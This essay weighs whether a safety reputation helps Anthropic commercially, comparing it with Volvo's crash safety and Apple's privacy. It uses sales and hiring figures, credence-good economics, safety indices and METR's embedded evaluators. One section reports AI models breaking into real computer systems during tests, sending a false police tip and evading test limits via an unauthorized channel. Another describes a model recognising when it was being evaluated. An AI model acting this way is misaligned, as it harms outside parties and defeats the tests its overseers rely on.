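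### Why businesses buy Claude

The AI companies' sales are much larger and harder to interpret. In summer 2025, Anthropic told investors it had $3.1 billion in revenue from its API and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion from its own, according to Kahn. Businesses use these APIs to build AI models into their own products. The revenue figures are better evidence than the survey by Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic and whose numbers OpenAI disputes. But they cover only part of each company's sales, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, earned far more than Anthropic from subscriptions.

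Anthropic has since grown enormously, taking in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its IPO filing listed 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Buyers are clearly rewarding the company, but they may be doing so for reasons other than safety.

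Kahn asked several companies why they chose Claude. A Salesforce executive said that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure than its rivals, and Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported their view. The other reasons in his article concern how well Claude does the work. Figma, which makes design software, chose Claude for a new product because it wrote better code. IBM liked how it handled old programming languages such as COBOL, which is still used on bank mainframes. Novo Nordisk compared many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations.

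Kahn calls safety a persuasive selling point, but he also writes that Claude has been winning business customers largely because it performs better at tasks they care about. His examples better support the second claim. Like the students at MIT, executives who talk to a magazine about a supplier are stating preferences, and security sounds like a more responsible reason for choosing Claude than its already being available in the company's cloud account. Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, so many companies could adopt it easily.

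Price probably worked against Anthropic. Rivals' models were considerably cheaper in late 2025, and businesses paid more for Claude because a small gain in accuracy on an important task was worth the extra money. An IBM executive told Kahn that a coding product built only on Claude would probably have missed its target price. Anthropic has since told investors in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

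The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that buyers respond to performance. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 largely to users' dislike of several recent Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety was much the same as in previous quarters. He also blames the 30-day retention of customers' data that came with Fable, a safety measure that, if he is right, lost Anthropic some sales.

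Analysts and managers give performance and cost similar weight. When PitchBook scored how well Anthropic could defend its position, it began with the company's ten-point lead over OpenAI on a coding test. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* draws on a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI at their companies, in which the most common measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). A manager who judges a project by productivity may still refuse to buy a model that leaks secrets. Banks and hospitals may use safety as a minimum standard for shortlisting suppliers, then choose among them on performance and price.

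Safety work can also improve the product directly. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and Kahn credits the method with some of the model's better performance. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told him that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. If research on making models follow human intentions also makes them follow instructions at work, customers who buy a dependable assistant help to pay for that research, though they would buy the same assistant from a company that had never mentioned catastrophic risk.

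There is little evidence on whether people would pay extra for safer AI. The closest experiment, published in 2022 by Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert, tested other qualities. More than 1,000 Germans chose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price, energy use and whether they explained their decisions. Participants valued explanations, but a small price increase was enough to cancel this out, and they hardly cared about energy use. Explanations help the user, whereas saving energy mostly helps other people, as protection against an engineered pandemic would. People fear pandemics more than wasted energy, so the comparison may understate demand for safety, but it gives no reason to expect customers to pay much to protect others.

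### Two jumps in downloads

People have twice rushed to Claude after Anthropic took a stand. The first time was in February 2026, when its Super Bowl advertising mocked ads in chatbots. The data firm Appfigures estimated that American downloads of the Claude app were 32% higher in the three days starting on game day than in the three days before. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas found that Claude's daily users rose 11%, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT. Any amusing commercial shown to more than 100 million viewers would probably have raised downloads, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people dislike ads in chatbots.

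The second jump came at the end of that month, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower, another data firm, estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37% on February 27 and a further 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and on February 28 people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate.

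Anthropic did not pay for this publicity, and many of the new users were responding to harms that might fall on other people. This is the best evidence so far that some consumers will reward an AI company for a principle that does not mainly benefit them. But a download is free, and many people had political reasons for siding against the Trump administration. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's income, and the dispute gave some of them a reason to hesitate. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could bring "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay or decide against purchases.

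### Researchers who want to work on safety

Staff may reward Anthropic's safety stance more reliably than customers do. Thompson argues in Stratechery that the company can offer researchers the chance both to build something extraordinary and to be someone who worries about its dangers. He thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because it was divided over whether to be a research lab or a consumer business. In his view, it settled that conflict by losing "huge amounts of talent", particularly to Anthropic.

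Some numbers support him. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over a two-year period. Google DeepMind had kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Kahn also reports that Anthropic's mission made it easier to keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company at the end of 2025.

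DeepMind's 78% is a reason for caution about crediting Anthropic's retention to its mission, since DeepMind kept almost as many people without making safety so central to its identity. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, because their shares were rising fast and investors valued the company at $183 billion in August 2025. Engineers also like to join a winning company. Still, the mission probably made some difference. In experiments on online job markets, published in 2016, Vanessa Burbano found that people asked for lower pay after reading about an employer's good works.

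A safety reputation probably helps Anthropic more by attracting researchers than by lowering their pay. Suppose a thousand researchers each accepted $500,000 a year less to work there. The company would save $500 million, which is under 1% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would gain far more if a few of them made its next model clearly better than OpenAI's. Volvo attracts engineers who care about crashes, and Apple attracts people who care about encryption, but neither depends as heavily on a small group of specialists whom every competitor is trying to hire.

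Unlike most customers, many of these specialists care how a company handles catastrophic risk, and they will choose an employer partly on that basis. Anthropic can therefore profit, through its hiring, from precautions that protect strangers, even if no customer would pay for them. This works only while enough of the people it needs share that concern. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, and Dario Amodei told Kahn that the company now had to teach new recruits the understanding of AI that its early staff had shared.

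### The airlines' silence

A safety stance might also drive buyers away, which is why Gioino thinks Anthropic should learn from the airlines, which keep safety out of their advertising. She argues that people who hear that one company is careful about a danger also learn that the danger exists, and may associate it with every company in the business, including the careful one. Airlines now leave safety to the compulsory briefing before takeoff, which many have turned into a comic film or a song.

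She cites a Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll she also cites, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. Amodei has replied that warnings from him and other chief executives did not cause this unease. He blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases.

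The timing of the rise in public concern about AI fits Gioino's case poorly. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still about 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic. Warnings may have contributed, but in 2023 they also came from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic ran its first big advertising campaign only in September 2025, so its commercials could have added to the more recent rise among young people, but so could worries about jobs.

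People who fear flying can protect themselves by not flying, but people who fear that AI might help terrorists make a virus don't make themselves safer by canceling a Claude subscription, so they might as well keep using it. This may be why people use AI more and more while trusting it so little, a pattern Gioino notes. Their fear is more likely to affect how they vote than what they buy.

Even if Anthropic's warnings put people off AI, its own sales could still rise if worried buyers preferred the company that seemed to take the danger seriously. For example, if Anthropic had 20% of the market, and its warnings shrank the market by 5% but raised its share to 22%, its sales would rise by 4.5% while its competitors' would fall by more than 7%. The gain would last only as long as Anthropic looked safer than the others. One disaster involving Claude could end it, because customers could switch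 to a competitor, just as passengers could choose an airline other than Pan Am after the Lockerbie bombing.

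## How buyers can check a claim of privacy or safety

A car buyer will know within a week whether the seats are comfortable, but it is much harder to know whether the car would protect her in a crash. Most drivers never have a serious crash, and those who do can't find out how another make of car would have performed in it. Similarly, an iPhone owner who has never had a privacy problem doesn't know whether Apple guarded her data well or nobody tried to misuse it.

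Economists call such a product a credence good because it has a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Repairs are a standard example. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the old gearbox needed replacing.

Buyers who cannot inspect a quality often rely on a brand, assuming that a well-known company has a lot to lose. Suppose a company could save *g* by secretly skimping on safety, outsiders would find out with probability *d*, and exposure would cost it *L* in lost sales. Skimping pays only if *g* is greater than *d* × *L*. If a carmaker could save $50 million with weaker steel and exposure would cost it $2 billion, even a 5% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $100 million, twice what it would save. A strong brand increases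 *L* but not *d*, so it doesn't protect buyers when outsiders have no chance of finding out.

Reputation may also be weaker than this theory suggests. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, published in 2011, reports a laboratory experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers. Letting sellers build a reputation did little to improve the market, while making them liable for inadequate service helped a lot. But real brands last longer than a laboratory experiment, and journalists watch them.

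### Crash tests and death rates

Volvo's accident researchers have studied real crashes since 1970, but their work helps Volvo's engineers more than it helps a skeptical buyer, because the company employs them and decides what they study. Since the 1990s, buyers have also had independent crash tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. Euro NCAP, backed by European governments and motoring clubs, published its first results in 1997. Insurers want fewer injuries to pay for and have no reason to favor Volvo.

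Carmakers design for the tests they expect, so a new test is especially informative. In 2012 IIHS introduced one in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Of the first 11 midsize luxury cars it tested, only the Volvo S60 and the Acura TL earned the top rating, while models from Audi, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz were rated poor. Volvo had been running a similar test since the late 1980s, when no published rating depended on it, which is good evidence that its engineers were designing for real crashes and not just for ratings. Other carmakers then strengthened their cars, in some cases mainly on the driver's side, the side IIHS tested, so IIHS began testing the passenger's side too.

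A crash test covers one kind of crash. To estimate how often people die in a particular model, IIHS works out how many of its drivers are killed for every million registered vehicle years. Each car adds one such year for every 12 months that it stays registered. If 100,000 cars of one model stay on the road for three years and nine of their drivers die, the rate is 30. IIHS counts only drivers because every car has one, while the number of passengers varies.

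Volvo does well on this measure. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) gives a driver death rate of 7 for the four-wheel-drive versions of both the XC60 and the XC90. The average was 37 for all 2023 models and 17 for midsize luxury SUVs. The institute also calculates how often a model's crashes kill the driver of the other vehicle. That rate was 25 for the XC60 and 24 for the XC90, against an average of 53. The two Volvos were among only six models that ranked in the best 20 on both measures.

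Some of this could be luck, because the numbers of deaths are small. A model with two deaths in 300,000 registered vehicle years has a rate of about 7 per million. If it were as dangerous as the average midsize luxury SUV, about five deaths would be expected, but it would have two or fewer about 12% of the time. IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* prints a margin of error beside each rate for this reason. Volvo's results have also varied. The XC90 had no driver deaths in the edition on 2011 models, but the car site Torque News noted that no Volvo made the list of safest models in a later edition.

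The other difficulty is that death rates also depend on who drives the cars. IIHS adjusts for drivers' age and sex, but not for how fast or how far they drive. People who choose a Volvo because they worry about crashes probably drive more carefully than people who choose a Dodge Charger, so Volvo's reputation may lower its death rate regardless of how its cars are engineered. Factors other than design can make a large difference. The two-wheel-drive Volkswagen Atlas had an other-driver death rate of 94, while the four-wheel-drive version, which is nearly the same car, had a rate of 13.

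Crash tests avoid this problem because nobody is driving. But in the front test a car hits a fixed barrier at 40 mph, so the crash energy depends on the car's own weight, and buyers cannot use the ratings to compare a small car with an SUV. Buyers who look at both kinds of evidence can still conclude with some confidence that a recent Volvo is among the safer cars to be in, along with several BMWs, Toyotas and others.

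### Volvo's monster truck

In October 1990 Volvo ran a television commercial in which a pickup truck with huge tires drove over a row of cars, crushing all of them except a Volvo 240 station wagon. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reports that the film crew had reinforced the roofs of three used Volvos, first with wood and later with steel, and had removed the roof supports from the other cars.

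The Texas attorney general received a tip and sued. Volvo withdrew the advertisements, paid the state $316,250 for its investigation and apologized in paid newspaper notices. A senior executive said the company had learned only about a week earlier what its advertising agency and the production company had done, and that it "feels pretty dumb". In 1991 Volvo and the agency each paid $150,000 in a federal case.

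These sums were trivial for a carmaker, and the damage to Volvo's credibility was the larger risk. The crew of Volvo's next crash commercial signed statements that they had used no tricks, and two Los Angeles Dodgers employees who normally timed fastballs checked the cars' speed with radar guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return*. But a company that chooses its own test can mislead people without faking anything. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety criticized the test, pointing out that the government's tests were mostly at 35 mph and Volvo's crash was at 30, and that side crashes, which the commercial did not show, killed three times as many people as rear ones.

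### What outsiders can see at Apple

Apple publishes a detailed guide to its security, and independent researchers reverse-engineer its software. In October 2013, researchers at the French firm Quarkslab showed that users had to trust Apple's claim that it couldn't read iMessages, because Apple ran the directory where phones looked up each other's encryption keys. Apple could have added its own key to the directory and read the messages. The researchers had no evidence that it had done so, and Apple said it had no plans to. Ten years later, Apple gave users a way to check the keys themselves.

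Researchers who can find a weakness in code cannot easily find out what a company does with data it already holds. In July 2019, six months after Apple put up its billboard in Las Vegas, the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to a small share of recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to grade its answers. They often heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, because Siri sometimes switched itself on by mistake. Apple had not clearly told users that people might listen. The public found out because one of the contractors talked, as somebody had about Volvo's commercial.

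Apple apologized, stopped keeping recordings by default, and let only its own employees listen, and only to recordings from users who agreed. It later settled a class action over accidental recordings for $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. The deal became public in January 2025, and owners could claim up to $20 a device. The settlement equaled roughly nine hours of Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year, which totaled about $94 billion.

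By then Apple had designed a system that was meant to need less trust. Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. The programmer Willison (2024) identified the problem it tries to solve, which is how outsiders can know that the software in Apple's data center is the same software they have inspected. The system works roughly as follows:

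1. Apple publishes the software for each release. It also enters a digital fingerprint of the software, a code that changes if anyone alters the software, in a public log.
2. When a phone wants to send a request, the servers have to identify themselves. A security chip in each server signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. The phone looks for that fingerprint in the log and refuses to send anything if it isn't there.
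4. If it is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address.
5. The server sends back an answer and deletes the request.

Outsiders can check much of this. Researchers can inspect each release, confirm that the log is consistent, and run the server software on a Mac to test it, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains. Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a serious weakness, according to The Stack's *Apple opens up new Private Cloud for security researchers*. To start recording requests, Apple would have to publish the software that did so or defeat the checks on its customers' phones.

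Buyers still have to trust Apple for the rest. Apple designs the security chip and vouches for it, and outsiders can't inspect the data centers for tampered hardware. Apple has released the source code for only some components, so researchers have to work out what the others do from the finished software. The phone that does the checking also runs Apple's code. Very few iPhone owners will ever look at the log, so they rely on strangers to check it and publicize any problems. This is still much better than what Siri's users had in 2019, when the only safeguard was Apple's word.

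### Grades for AI companies

A bank can check some of what it wants from an AI model by giving it a thousand old loan files and counting the mistakes. This test cannot show whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, or what the developer's unreleased models are doing. Buyers can therefore judge much of customer-facing safety from experience, but protection against catastrophic risk is almost a pure credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

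The main public evidence is the system card, a long document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card, and even outside contributions depend on the developer's help. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, contributed a summary to the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

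The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known source for comparing companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. They graded each company against absolute standards rather than against the others, and no company did well. Two of the six categories roughly match the two meanings of AI safety. "Current harms" covers much of what affects users today, and "existential safety" covers preparation for catastrophe.

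| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six categories. It was clearly ahead on current harms, but on existential safety, the subject it warns about most, it got the same grade as OpenAI.

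eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, so the index differs from a crash test. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, which rewards a company for publishing its policies whether or not they work. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though that bias should lower every company's grades, including Anthropic's. The index only covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the most embarrassing events of the year.

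### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than a system card, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could look at this material on the public's behalf. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

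These terms are better than the previous ones, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those older terms, although Anthropic did not remove anything from it.

The first big report under closer access appeared on November 5. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without payment, and interviewed about fifteen people to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the result: METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a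 warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked that day for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the evidence, but did not justify keeping it from a committee that could read it in private. That seems right, unless Anthropic thinks the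 committee would leak it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answered no in September, after Amodei had promised such access but before Anthropic announced the details. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

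Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority and about its staffing, since the November assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at a company with thousands. The charge that METR is too friendly looks weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out the second finding. METR raises *d*, the chance that somebody outside the company finds a problem, even if it can't make Anthropic fix the problem or show the public all of its evidence.

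### Tests that reached real computers

In 2026, outsiders learned about Anthropic's mistakes mostly from Anthropic itself. Between late July and early September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

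In October Anthropic reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Police software or staff had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

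Its competitors had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. In July, several OpenAI agents got around a test's limits by communicating through an unauthorized message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair.

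These disclosures are hard for a buyer to use. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. Carmakers can conceal less, because the American death rates come from a federal database of fatal crashes, not from the manufacturers. Without something similar for AI, a buyer cannot tell from four disclosed break-ins whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals' or whether Anthropic is more honest about such incidents.

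### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own.

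Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, four months after the institute had ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because a company can be the best of nine and still get a C+. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between Claude and ChatGPT, but deciding whether anybody should build such systems requires the absolute grade. Volvo's customers rarely had to think about this difference, since few people ever argued against making cars.

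Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. He did not present it as a reply, and it would not have satisfied critics who object to the race itself. More testing would not settle this disagreement either, because both sides agree that self-improving AI could be very dangerous. They disagree about whether a careful company makes things better by taking part.

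### Why AI evaluations are not yet crash tests

A crash test recreates an event that engineers understand well. Every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Researchers can also compare the results with what happens on the road. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

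Some AI evaluations resemble this. A tester can give every model the same thousand attempts to extract bomb-making instructions and count how many succeed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, was asking for more such tests when she said in an EconoTimes article that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. But evaluators can't check a test for catastrophic risk against past catastrophes, so they have to think of the failures before they happen. Probably nobody had a test, for example, for whether Claude would send the police a false tip about a murder.

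Even a model with a perfect test score may still fail on rare occasions. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful when people are looking for ways around the safeguards.

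Cars normally cannot detect that they are being tested, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its ordinary results probably made it look slightly better behaved than it was. The reverse problem caused the break-ins of 2026, when models treated real systems as part of a test.

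Buyers could check claims against how models perform in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, but that takes time and access to customers' data. IIHS published its death rates for 2023 models in July 2026. Anthropic released Mythos to selected users in spring 2026 and had METR assessing Mythos 5.1 by September. By the time anyone had three years of records on a Claude model, most customers would have stopped using it. Collecting those records would also mean keeping more of the data that privacy-minded customers want deleted.

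## What companies did when the principle became expensive

Buyers who cannot inspect a company's servers or safeguards can still watch what it does when its principle costs money. If most corporate principles are strategy credits, a company would be expected to keep its stance where it costs little and compromise where it threatens the company's core income or access to a market. Anyone could make this prediction seem true afterwards by assuming that every principle a company kept had cost it little, so a fair test has to use the cost that managers could have foreseen when they decided.

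### An iPhone in San Bernardino

In December 2015 a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but could not safely guess its passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong tries. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn this protection off. Tim Cook refused in an open letter, arguing that the same software would open other iPhones and that governments would keep asking for it once it existed.

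The Justice Department told the court that the refusal appeared to rest on Apple's "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". Refusing suited the business, because complying would have weakened a selling point in every country where Apple sells phones, while refusing meant legal fees and some bad publicity. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott, but nobody threatened to keep iPhones out of American shops. The investigators and the victims' families had more to lose than Apple. The government dropped the case in March after an outside firm got into the phone, so no court decided whether Apple had to obey.

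Apple was more accommodating about data on its own servers. It had already given the FBI the phone's older iCloud backups, which it could read. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt such backups so that Apple itself could not read them. Apple did so after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason.

### iCloud in China and Britain

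A 2017 Chinese law required companies to keep Chinese users' data in China. In February 2018 Apple handed storage of mainland users' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and moved the encryption keys to China as well. Apple took in about $52 billion from Greater China that financial year, a fifth of its revenue, and Chinese factories assembled nearly all its iPhones.

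Apple said that it had argued against the rule and lost, and that closing iCloud in China would have left its customers there with a worse service and less privacy. It also said that it controlled the keys and had built no back door. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese state employees ran the computers and that the keys were stored in the same data centers. Security experts told the paper that Apple could do little to stop the government from accessing the data. The paper did not show that the government had done so, but Apple's Chinese customers bore that risk while Apple kept its market. Cook had warned in 2016 that governments will use a tool once it exists, and his warning applies just as well to keys in a building that the state runs.

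Apple's response in Britain is harder to classify. In December 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and photos so that Apple cannot read them. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted data, and according to the *Washington Post* the order covered users worldwide. The next month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a back door and never would, and it challenged the order before a tribunal.

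Apple kept its promise not to build the tool, but its British customers lost the protection. The company gave up almost no revenue, since few people buy a phone for an optional backup setting. Defying the order by leaving the setting on would have been expensive. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users, and Apple was still withholding the setting. American pressure probably did more than Apple's withdrawal of the setting to protect users outside Britain.

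### Google's $20 billion

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser, by giving it a share of the advertising revenue from searches made there. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta put the payment for 2022 at an estimated $20 billion. That was about a sixth of Apple's operating profit for the financial year, and it came from the kind of advertising business that Cook had been criticizing since 2014.

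In a 2018 interview with Axios, Cook defended the payments by saying that Google's search engine was the best and pointing to the limits on tracking that Apple had built into Safari. The first point is reasonable, because most people would pick Google anyway. But Apple could let them pick it without taking the money, and Google would not pay $20 billion for a default that made no difference. Testimony in the antitrust case showed that Apple had discussed making DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, the default in Safari's private mode. Apple's head of AI opposed the idea, partly because DuckDuckGo relied on Microsoft for its results and might protect privacy less than it advertised. The payments continued, and Google still receives searches from iPhone owners who never change the default.

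### Photos of child abuse

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that Americans uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a list from child-protection organizations, and Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. More than 90 civil-liberties groups objected that governments would soon demand searches for other pictures, such as political ones. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. It later defended the decision with much the same argument as its critics.

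Little income depended on this choice. Apple risked some of its reputation among customers who care about privacy, whereas most of the children in the pictures have no dealings with the company. In 2020 Apple made 265 reports of suspected abuse images to the American clearing house. Facebook made more than 20 million, though it has far more shared material to search. In December 2024 victims sued Apple on behalf of up to 2,680 people, seeking more than $1.2 billion. To them, privacy looks like an excuse for doing nothing. The case is weak evidence about whether Apple would keep its stance under financial pressure, because the more private option was also the cheaper one.

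### Whether privacy held back Apple's AI

In March 2025 Apple postponed a more personal version of Siri that it had been advertising since 2024. Commentators often blamed the delay on Apple's privacy rules. The company did not want to train models on customers' messages and photos, and it preferred models small enough to run on a phone, which are weaker than the largest ones.

The second restriction probably did some harm, but the first cannot explain much, because OpenAI and Anthropic built their first good models before they had many customers to collect data from. The *New York Times* and Bloomberg also reported more ordinary problems at Apple, including executives who doubted the value of chatbots and a finance department that was slow to pay for chips.

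In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. The companies said the AI would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can check. Bloomberg had earlier put the price at about $1 billion a year, or a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022. Apple could be late and then buy what it lacked because it had phones to sell in the meantime, whereas an AI developer that fell as far behind would not have had that income.

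### Volvo's speed limit and its missing sensor

In March 2019 Volvo announced that all its new cars would have a top speed of 180 km/h (112 mph) from 2020. Håkan Samuelsson, its chief executive, said the limit would be worthwhile if it saved even one life. He accepted that it would not please everybody but expected it to attract other customers. Volvo mainly risked losing buyers in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit. Almost everywhere else, driving faster than 180 km/h was already illegal. Buyers who wanted more speed could choose the Polestar 2, from Volvo's sister brand, which reached 205 km/h. The limit therefore cost Volvo little, and the company kept it. Some drivers found it patronizing, and it probably saved few lives, since few crashes happen above 180 km/h.

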